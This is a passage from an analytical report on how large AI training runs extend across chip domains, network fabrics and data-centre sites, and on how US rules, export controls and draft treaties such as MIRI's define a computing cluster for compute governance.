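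The estimate of 18 minutes between failures implies that each server fails almost three times as often as in the smaller job, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that lower rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. A 10-minute restart would then take up about a fifth of the time, which a developer might accept.

Meta addressed this by treating each copy of the model, which can occupy thousands of GPUs, as a separate unit. When a GPU fails, only its copy stops and the others continue. The returning copy fetches the current state from other GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero for one step while it catches up. In the 98,000-GPU setting, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80%. The engineers found no significant loss of model quality, but they tested it on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

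With this method, the set of chips in the run can change from one step to the next, which is faster than a TPU job swaps in a spare cube. The fabric the chips share stays the same, so it is easier to declare than the set of chips.

### Is the fabric the better unit?

The published runs in the table each spanned between 60 and several thousand domains but seem to have stayed on one fabric, so a run matches the fabric much better than the domain. The GPUs on a fabric can be very tightly coupled. During OpenAI's 50,000-GPU job, a fault in one optical part briefly cut some of the links to three servers, which held 12 of the GPUs, and the throughput of the entire job dropped by about 25% for a minute.

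The total number of chips on a fabric is therefore a reasonable upper bound on an ordinary run at one site, though often a loose one. Meta used at most two-thirds of its 24,000-GPU cluster for Llama 3 405B, and OpenAI describes several jobs sharing a cluster without slowing one another. A cloud company's fabric might serve hundreds of customers who never work together. An agreement that treated each fabric as one potential run would overstate what such a company is doing, much as declaring a full TPU pod does when its operator rents it out in small slices.

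A definition of "fabric" also has to include slow links between blocks. If an agreement treated chips as one unit only when they had full bandwidth between them, Meta's Llama 3 cluster would have counted as eight units of 3,072 GPUs, and the run would have crossed at least five boundaries between units with little loss of speed. The rails that Araujo and colleagues mention cause a similar problem. An inspector following the network cables would find several separate fabrics, although the GPUs in a server can pass data from one rail to another over NVLink. A workable definition would cover every accelerator that can reach another over the training network at any speed, including through links inside a server.

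Some newer kinds of training don't need all their GPUs on the same fabric. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The Beam developers used about 10,500 GPUs for this over roughly four weeks. For every GPU that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran it to generate attempts, so only about 1,600 to 2,100 did the updating. The others need occasional fresh copies of the parameters and send back mostly text. This takes far less bandwidth than pretraining, so they can be on a different fabric from the GPUs that update the model. The isolated environments in which the Beam model carried out its tasks were already spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions.

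Fabrics can also grow during the life of an agreement. Meta's network already connects more than 100,000 GPUs in neighbouring buildings, and Si and colleagues describe it as extensible, with new buildings joining the same fabric over time. Each new connection would need a ledger entry, as new fibres between TPU pods would.

Two fabrics with no direct connection can also train one model. According to Patel and Nishball, one major firm was already doing this in 2024. It trained across several InfiniBand islands and sent the traffic between them over its front-end network, the ordinary Ethernet that connects servers to storage and the outside world. They write that Google trained across several TPU pods in the same way before it had Virgo. An operator could therefore correctly declare two separate fabrics and still use both for a single run.

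## Training across buildings and campuses

Chips in different buildings have to exchange data over optical fibre. According to *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026), Google spreads its chips out because electric power is far harder to move than data. The company therefore builds data centres where it can get energy and divides jobs among campuses over its long-distance network.

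### What the fibre can carry

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre. SemiAnalysis has described three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles apart, and another about 50 miles away. A signal takes at least 0.12 milliseconds to travel 15 miles and 0.4 milliseconds to travel 50. Over 1,000 km it takes 5 milliseconds, nearly 800 times the 6.5 microseconds that OpenAI measured between two machines on one fabric.

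That delay matters little for an exchange that happens once every few seconds, but it badly slows traffic that chips send at every layer. If the experts of each DeepSeek-V3 layer were split between two sites 1,000 km apart, the 232 expert exchanges per forward and backward pass would add at least 1.2 seconds of signal delay, even with unlimited bandwidth. NVIDIA therefore favours data and pipeline parallelism between data centres and considers tensor and expert parallelism unsuitable there.

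Bandwidth is easier to buy. With standard equipment, one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s in each direction. Two sites each training a copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could exchange gradients, 1.34 TB from each site, over that pair in 0.21 seconds.

An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for training across campuses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) estimates that a 10 Gb/s business connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters in one second. Developers therefore lay fibre reserved for training.

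### Reported runs and claimed capacity

Google has trained models across data centres since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on its first Gemini models, describes combining TPU v4 pods in several data centres to train the largest, Gemini Ultra. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous data parallelism over several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre. In synchronous training, no pod can start the next step until the gradients from all pods have been summed.

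Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. After each one, the system dropped the slice with the fault and continued with the rest, losing tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Training ran at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovered.

Google has not published the number of pods. Epoch AI estimates 2 to 20, assuming a run of 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that lasted 100 days at 30% utilisation, and suspects the pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings. If both figures are right, an inspector would have underestimated the run by a factor of 2 to 20 by assuming it fitted in one pod, and by a factor of 2 to 4 by assuming it fitted in one building.

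In 2025, NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI.

Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Google can now connect more than a million TPU 8t chips across several sites into one training cluster, or up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs. One Virgo fabric links at most 134,000 of these TPUs or 80,000 of these GPUs, so the TPU cluster would need at least eight fabrics and the GPU cluster at least twelve. The announcement doesn't describe a training run of either size.

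Microsoft has similar plans. Epoch AI cites the company's vision of a network for training across distant regions of its Azure cloud, and notes that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to draw several gigawatts. Epoch AI treats the cross-region training as a plan and mentions no completed run.

| Case | Places | Chips | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | several data centres | several pods of 4,096 | reported run |
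| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | several data centres | several pods of 8,960 | reported run |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | two data centres, 1,000 km apart | – | reported test |
| Google, TPU 8t, 2026 | several sites | over 1,000,000 | claimed capacity |
| Google, Rubin GPUs, 2026 | several sites | up to 960,000 | claimed capacity |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | several regions | – | announced plan |

### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

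Epoch AI also estimated what a much larger training run would need if no single site could power it. It picked 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each and about 10 GW in total. In its plan, a data centre near each plant would connect to the others through a ring of about 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would hold around 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest run to date.

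The design uses data parallelism between sites. The researchers assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds. The researchers wanted each exchange between sites to take no more than about 5% of each step, or 250 milliseconds.

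At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total about 1.15 petabits, and the exchange sends roughly that much in each direction over each link of the ring. This takes 190 milliseconds on a 6-petabit-per-second link, and signal delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 220. The whole run would take at most five days longer than on a single site, and less if the exchanges overlapped with computation.

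Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but carrying it would take only about 120 fibre pairs, fewer than the 144 in a standard cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together, that is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

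An average site in this design has 160,000 GPUs, so its two links provide about 75 Gb/s per GPU in each direction. That is about a fifth of the bandwidth each GPU has outside its rack, a much smaller drop than the 18-fold drop at the edge of a GB200 rack.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research suggesting that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the 10 GW run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 0.22-second exchange after every step would make the run about 80% longer. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange but not the 24 milliseconds of delay, which alone would add about 9% to each step.

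Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, because long links add points of failure, complicate the software and require construction permits in many places. It expects them to use multiple campuses when they need more than about 10 GW. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the American grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are often reluctant to commit to one very large customer.

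### Exchanging less often

The links in Epoch AI's design would carry data for about 0.2 seconds of every 5 and be idle for the rest. A developer could manage with much less bandwidth by exchanging data less often, or by sending it while the chips compute. Low-communication training does both. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works in rounds:

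1. Several groups of chips, called learners, start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each learner trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimiser.
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started the round with. The difference, called the outer gradient, contains the combined effect of all *H* steps.
4. The learners average their outer gradients.
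5. A second optimiser applies this average to the starting parameters. Every learner takes the result as its new copy, and the next round begins.

Simply averaging the learners' parameters is a special case of the last step. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the changes from previous rounds into the next round.

An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient because both have one number per parameter. The learners send it once per round of *H* steps instead of once per step, so total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. If the gradient has size *S* and a step takes *t* seconds, a data-parallel exchange between many sites needs an average bandwidth of about 2*S*/*t* per site, and DiLoCo needs 2*S*/(*Ht*). For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a 10-second step, ordinary data parallelism needs about 2.1 Tb/s per site, and DiLoCo with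 24 steps per round needs about 90 Gb/s. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 would reduce DiLoCo's requirement to 22 Gb/s.

The original DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so it doesn't reduce peak traffic. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the parameters into fragments and synchronises each fragment at a different step of the round. The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, which hardly affects the model if the lag is short. The learners still move in lockstep, so a slow or broken one holds up the others.

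Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removed the need for learners to work in lockstep. A central program called the syncer, which runs on CPUs, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends the updated fragment back. The learners never wait for the syncer. If a learner fails, the others continue, and it later gets a recent copy of the model from a working one.

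The learners exchange little data with each other, but the chips within each learner still exchange gradients at every step, along with any traffic from tensor or expert parallelism. Low-communication training therefore reduces the bandwidth a developer needs between groups of chips, while the fast domain remains as useful as before within each group.

### Results so far

Google's engineers tested the method on versions of its Gemma 4 models, synchronising fragments every 24 steps. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens by eight learners, averaged 69.8 on seven text benchmarks and 58.8 on seven image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary data parallelism. In a separate test with 9 billion parameters and 141 billion tokens, the method scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism.

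In a simulation of eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needs 183 Gb/s of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 90% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3 Gb/s, or 0.75 Gb/s with 4-bit compression. The reduction is more than 24-fold partly because the exchanges overlap with computation.

The engineers also ran a real test over long distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions. With 2 to 5 Gb/s of long-distance bandwidth, training ran at about the speed of the same method in a single data centre. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation. But the technical paper gives a range of 10 to 20 times or more, and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a large project would reserve enough bandwidth in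 advance.

Douillard's announcement also presents the new method's resistance to failures too favorably. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the method with eight learners spent 88% of the cluster's time on useful training. The announcement compares this with 27% for ordinary data parallelism that stops whenever any chip fails. A version that drops the faulty slice and continues, as Google already did for Gemini 2.5, reached 58% in the same simulation. The engineers arbitrarily assumed one interruption per chip per year, more than three times the rate implied by Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

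Splitting a run among more learners can lower the model's quality. Each learner trains on different data, and Google's engineers found that the learners' outer gradients are nearly at right angles to each other. Averaging *M* of them shrinks the update by a factor of about the square root of *M*, so with 16 learners the update is about a quarter as long as any one learner's. The engineers reduced this shrinkage by averaging the lengths and directions separately. Even so, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 33.6 on images with 16 learners, against 37.6 with eight and 38.2 with ordinary data parallelism, though text scores barely changed. The engineers expect larger models and more data to reduce the loss in quality, and their results with eight learners improved relative to data parallelism as they added data.

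A run divided among several learners can also use spare chips as they become available elsewhere. To simulate this, the engineers began a further test with four learners and at times raised the number to 16. Total computation stayed the same, and training time fell by 38%, almost exactly the ideal figure. With data parallelism, the same extra chips cut training time by only 20%, and smaller additions did not shorten it at all, mainly because new chips had to receive the model before the run could continue.

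The largest low-communication run with published details took place outside the big companies. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most of them presumably with the minimum of eight B200 GPUs. Each participant trained independently for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing. An earlier internet run, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, used a form of DiLoCo with 100 steps per round, and its chips spent only 82% of the time computing.

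Covenant's method compresses updates to 1/146 of their 32-bit size. For every 4,096 numbers, a participant sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The participant keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update. This probably explains why 2-bit values worked here, even though Google's engineers found that compressing full outer gradients to 2 bits ruined the model.

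The published connection speeds are probably wrong. An update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB after compression, and each participant has to download the updates from the other 19, about 37 GB in total. At the stated 500 megabits per second, the download would take ten minutes. At 500 megabytes per second it would take 75 seconds, close to the reported time. If the speeds are in megabytes per second, participants needed about 4 Gb/s, much faster than a typical home connection.

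This download also grows with the number of participants. With 100, each would fetch 195 GB per round, and at 500 megabytes per second the GPUs would compute only about 75% of the time. The developers could avoid that by adding the updates together somewhere first and sending out the sum.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. It did worse on some other tests, scoring 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest result.

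All these models are tiny compared with those of the leading companies. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives the estimates in the first three rows below.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | eight learners |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 groups over the internet |
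| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 groups over the internet |
| GPT-4 | – | – | about 2 × 10²⁵ | conventional |
| Grok 4 | – | – | about 5 × 10²⁶ | conventional |

Covenant-72B used about a fortieth of the computation that Patel and Nishball estimate for GPT-4 and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. Twenty groups of eight GPUs would fit in three NVL72 racks.

In an article on internet training, Epoch AI finds that such runs are growing about 20-fold a year and that training at the scale of the leading models is technically feasible, but it thinks their developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to do so this decade. That limit doesn't apply to Google or Microsoft, which already own large data centres in many places. For them the open question is how much quality low-communication training loses at a thousand times the size of Covenant-72B, and nobody has published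 a test of that.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs even less bandwidth between sites, because most of the chips run the model rather than update it. In the Beam project, about 80% of the GPUs did work that could, in principle, be done far from the other GPUs.

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the parameters take up 1.34 TB, so sending a fresh copy every hour to a site that only generates attempts needs an average of 3 Gb/s. The site can distribute the copy over its own fabric, so the figure is the same for 100 GPUs or 100,000. In the other direction, a billion tokens of generated text an hour come to about 4 GB at four bytes per token, and developers may also return some data about each token. Ordinary data parallelism for the same model would need about 2.1 Tb/s in each direction with 10-second steps.

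The drawback is that the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and they become less relevant the longer a site waits between copies. The GPUs that update the model still have to exchange gradients with one another, so they would normally stay on one fabric.

Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a 10 GW project to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are both easier to spread out than pretraining. It analysed a pure pretraining run as the worst case. It also warns that a new technique could again favour tightly connected chips.

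### The building compared with the domain

A building is a better guide than a domain to the size of a run. Even a 480-GPU run crosses dozens of domains, but most developers seem to train on chips at a single site. Google's Gemini training runs are the only reported cross-site runs near the largest scale. Training across domains is routine, but training across campuses takes dedicated fibre or a method that nobody has reported using at that scale.

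Training runs aren't limited to one building either, and the building fails as a counting unit for the largest runs, which would matter most to an agreement. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could remove the physical barrier at a building's edge for less than 1% of the cost of construction. It is also becoming harder to say which building a run is in. Koley and Singh write that Virgo can extend across several data centres, and Meta's fabric already does.

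Even a small building can take part in a larger training run. Under data parallelism, each site needs only enough chips to hold a copy of the model and finish its share of the batch in time. For Llama 3 405B, that could be a single GB200 rack. Covenant's participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model together using eight GPUs each. A threshold that exempted small sites would therefore exempt sites that can jointly train a model.

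For conventional pretraining, the best upper bound on the number of chips in one run is the total at all the sites a developer has joined with dedicated fibre. That bound is less reliable for low-communication training and reinforcement learning, because a few gigabits per second can be enough to include a site. The evidence for this is fairly strong for reinforcement learning, which needs little traffic by design. For low-communication pretraining, the evidence comes from models a thousand times smaller than the largest.

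## How laws and proposed agreements decide what counts as one cluster

US officials and legislators have had to define a cluster of AI chips several times since 2022, and researchers have written a definition for a possible treaty. Some definitions cover the chips in one data centre, while others cover those connected by a network above a certain speed or those within a certain amount of floor space. Most of the US definitions have lapsed or never took effect, but they show how much a small difference in wording can change the count. Applying all the definitions to one imaginary site makes this easier to see.

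### A site with two buildings

Suppose a company owns two buildings a few kilometres apart. Building A holds 40 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks on one fabric, or 2,880 GPUs. Building B holds one Google superpod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips. The site has 12,480 chips in 41 domains and two fabrics. Building A has 40 of the 41 domains but only 23% of the chips.

Three of the definitions below set their size threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, or 100 exaFLOP/s. None specifies a number format, though whether a site reaches the threshold depends on the format.

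| Format | Building A | Building B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 101 | 121 | 222 |
| 8-bit | 50 | about 60 | about 111 |
| 16-bit | 12 | below 60 | below 72 |

*Peak dense speed in exaFLOP/s. The TPU 8t's 16-bit speed can't be higher than its 8-bit speed.*

In 4-bit arithmetic, each building meets the threshold on its own, though Building A would fall below it if the company removed a single rack. In 8-bit arithmetic, only the two buildings together meet it. In 16-bit arithmetic, even the whole site falls short.

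The connection between the buildings also matters. It could be a slow 10 Gb/s link, which is an ordinary business connection, or a fast 51.2 Tb/s link, which a single pair of fibres can carry.

### Definitions by link speed

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any "large-scale computing cluster" they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own conditions, the requirement applied to a cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

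"Transitively" means that if machine 1 connects to machine 2 and machine 2 to machine 3, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct connection between 1 and 3. The word was a good choice because Meta's Llama 3 cluster would have counted as a single cluster under the order. Bandwidth was reduced between its blocks, but every link was still fast enough.

The order did not specify whether the speed that had to exceed 100 Gbit/s was that of one cable, one machine, or all the connections between two groups of machines combined. This matters for OpenAI's networks, which give each GPU eight 100 Gbit/s links. If the test applies to single links, none of these exceeds 100 Gbit/s, and the system that ran a 75,000-GPU job would not have counted as a cluster.

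The size threshold also became outdated quickly. When the order appeared, reaching 10²⁰ operations per second took about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 100,000 in 16-bit. It now takes 40 Rubin racks in 4-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA reportedly produces more than 1,000 racks a month, which would be enough for 25 such clusters.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any qualifying cluster they had or planned to have within six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

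The proposal raised the required link speed to over 300 Gbit/s, so the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described its threshold as higher than the order's. But the department also widened the definition by dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Under the proposal, machines in two distant buildings would have counted as one cluster if a fast enough link joined them, whereas the order would have counted them separately.

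Two smaller changes removed ambiguities that could greatly affect a cluster's measured computing power. The proposal excluded sparsity, so Building A could not be counted at 144 exaFLOP/s, the total implied by NVIDIA's advertised speed for running trained models. It also counted a multiply-and-add as two operations, as chip makers do. Counting it as one would have halved every figure in the table above. The proposal still did not specify a number format, though the phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the format in which a chip is fastest, which is now 4-bit. On that reading, the threshold gets easier to reach each time chip makers introduce a shorter format that is good enough for training.

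The duty to report also fell on whoever acquired or possessed a cluster. If one company owned Building A and another owned Building B, it is unclear who would have possessed the joined cluster, and each could have reported its own half in good faith.

The rule, which was meant to carry out the executive order, was never completed. President Trump revoked that order with another order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's notice to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025).

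California came close to adopting a similar definition in its bill SB 1047. The copy in the policy archive AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a computing cluster as machines transitively connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, that can be used to train AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the same wording in its analysis of an earlier version. The definition keeps the order's link speed but has no co-location test. The bill would have used it to decide which operators had to check on customers buying enough computing to train a very large model. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

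The two texts without a co-location test fit the way Google trained Gemini Ultra, across sites that the executive order would have counted separately. The order's boundary would usually have been right, but it was most likely to be wrong for the largest training runs. Network fabrics that extend over several data centres would also have caused arguments about where one data centre ends.

### Export controls: the chip's links and the size of the room

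The Commerce Department had already tried link speed as a boundary in export controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that met a computing speed threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, adding up all connections in both directions. The data-rate threshold targeted the links that make a fast domain possible.

NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, reached exactly 600 GB/s. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which kept the A100's computing speed but slowed its links to 400 GB/s, and then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both new chips were legal to sell in China. In October 2023 the department dropped the bandwidth test, so computing speed alone could bring a chip under control. It also added a test of computing speed relative to silicon area to prevent further workarounds.

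DeepSeek's later run on H800s supports that decision, since DeepSeek changed its model's design to suit the slower links and was still able to train it. Developers would probably respond the same way to a rule that capped the speed of links inside a domain.

The 2023 rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824. A Rubin GPU has a TPP of 140,000 in 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic and 64,000 in 16-bit. TPP therefore varies less with the number of bits than operations per second does.

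The export rules also define a "supercomputer" without reference to link speed. Since 2022, the term has meant a computing system with at least 100 PFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 PFLOP/s in 32-bit, within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That volume equals 6,400 square feet of floor, including the empty space between racks, at a rack height of 6.5 feet. The 2023 revision kept this definition. Supplying parts for such a machine in China can require a licence.

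Volume is a crude but useful measure of how closely chips are connected. Chips in a small space can exchange data with little delay, and an inspector can check the boundary with a tape measure. However, operators can cheaply spread racks over more floor and link them with fibre. NVIDIA rates a Vera Rubin rack at about 9.4 PFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so it takes 22 racks inside the envelope to count as a supercomputer. An operator who gave each rack about 28 square metres of floor would stay just under that threshold and would need only some extra metres of fibre to run all the racks as one machine.

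The choice of formats dates from machines built for physics simulations. Building A reaches 374 PFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, well above the threshold, and 96 PFLOP/s in 64-bit, just below it. Google advertises the TPU 8t pod's speed in 4-bit arithmetic, and its TPUs are designed for short formats. Building B may therefore not count as a supercomputer under this definition, although it would train a large model faster than Building A.

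### Sixteen H100s and 25 gigabits

The most detailed treaty definition of a cluster is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a US organisation that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if developers build it with current methods. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². To make this enforceable, it would require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

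A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, or more than the 1,280 GB of memory on 16 H100s. Chips belong to a networked cluster if they pass any one of three tests:

- they are physically co-located;
- the total bandwidth between separate hosts or chassis is more than 25 Gbit/s;
- somebody has networked them to perform workloads together.

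The executive order covered a cluster only if it met every test, while the draft covers one that meets any of them, which makes evasion much harder. Scher and colleagues give the example of three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building, which are a covered cluster even with no cable between them. An inspector could therefore classify a building without tracing cables. The third test covers chips that work together over a slow link, which none of the US definitions do, but an inspector could apply it only by finding out what the chips were doing.

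The second test needs tighter drafting. The text defines the bandwidth as the sum between distinct hosts. If that sum covered every host in the set, any computer with an internet connection to Building A would pass the test because of the links inside the building. The test makes sense only if it measures the bandwidth between two groups of hosts.

Scher and colleagues argue that hobbyists would rarely exceed the limits of 25 Gbit/s or 16 H100s by accident, because a link that fast outpaces internet connections outside data centres and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP unnoticed in 7.3 days, but would need an impractical two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate and those with fewer than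 100 to be quite difficult, and suggest that the 16-chip limit might still have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

New chips weaken the two-year margin, depending on how inspectors convert them to H100-equivalents. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or a TPP of 15,824. These two measures give the same result for an H100, but for a Rubin GPU they differ by more than a factor of two.

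| Measure | One Rubin GPU, in H100-equivalents | Rubin GPUs allowed without monitoring | Time for those GPUs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 4.0 | 3 | 7 months |
| TPP | 8.8 | 1 | 22 months |

*Times assume 4-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. The draft counts operations in the format used where that gives the higher total.*

Under the TPP measure, the draft's time limit stays almost as effective when a new chip generation arrives, but under the 16-bit measure, three unmonitored GPUs could do a prohibited run in well under a year. Negotiators would have to choose one measure, and TPP is clearly better here. The draft lets its technical body change the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

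A second worry is that a run could be spread over many small groups, each below the limit. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit partly to make that harder. In the run over the internet that produced Covenant-72B, each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs, or roughly 18 H100-equivalents, so each would just have qualified as a covered cluster. Their connections were probably around 4 Gbit/s, far below the 25 Gbit/s test, and only the third test would have joined them into a single cluster.

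The draft's ledger would not depend on counting clusters. A declared Building A would have 2,880 entries whether the treaty called it one cluster or forty, because the ledger lists chips. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the chips in its covered clusters, giving their location, type, quantity, interconnects and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Transfers would need 14 days' notice and approval, and broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. In nuclear safeguards terms, the facility is the area, the chip is the item, and the network is a property that the operator declares for each group of chips.

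### Laws that count only the training run

Lawmakers have since moved away from clusters. California's successor to SB 1047, SB 53, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and no longer defines a computing cluster. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists it as enacted on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also relies on cumulative training computation. No law or published negotiating text of 2026 seems to define the boundary of a cluster.

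A total for the run has the advantage of not needing a boundary. It includes computation across any number of domains, fabrics and campuses, so Gemini's training across data centres adds up to one figure. But it gives an inspector nothing to count. The example site would not be recorded until it was used for a run large enough to report, and the developer would then supply the figure.

A US executive order on data centre permits (Federal Register, 2025) covers any facility that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI, regardless of how its chips are networked. At NVIDIA's ratio of 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW, Building A needs about 7 MW. Building B would qualify only if each TPU, with its share of cooling, drew more than 10 kW, about four times as much as a Rubin GPU. Neither building is likely to qualify. The order is meant to speed up construction, so it doesn't need to test whether the chips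 work together.

Treaty proposals are less uniform than the laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with AI and other threats to humanity. Four set numerical thresholds. Of these, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues limits only the total computation for a training run, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The other three, including the one by Scher and colleagues, also limit or monitor computing speed.

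| Proposal | Speed that requires a licence or monitoring | Speed that is prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

Any limit on speed needs a rule for which chips to add together, but the rule matters less when the threshold is low. One Vera Rubin rack passes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so it would need a licence under the second proposal whatever network it is on. Building A is above 10¹⁹ even in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same proposal would prohibit it with or without a link to Building B. At 10²⁰, whether the buildings pass the threshold again depends on the number format and the link, as it did under the executive order, so high thresholds need careful definitions. Enforcing a low threshold, however, requires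 inspectors to find many small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten avoid deciding which chips form one cluster by adding up every chip that inspectors have not found. If the hidden chips together exceed the threshold, they treat a violation as possible. This is the safest assumption, and low-communication training makes it more reasonable than it would have been a few years ago. Under this assumption, a state could never reduce its suspected capacity by showing that its undeclared chips were far apart.

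### How many clusters the site has

Any part of a large cluster can satisfy these definitions as well, so the table counts only the largest separate groups that qualify.

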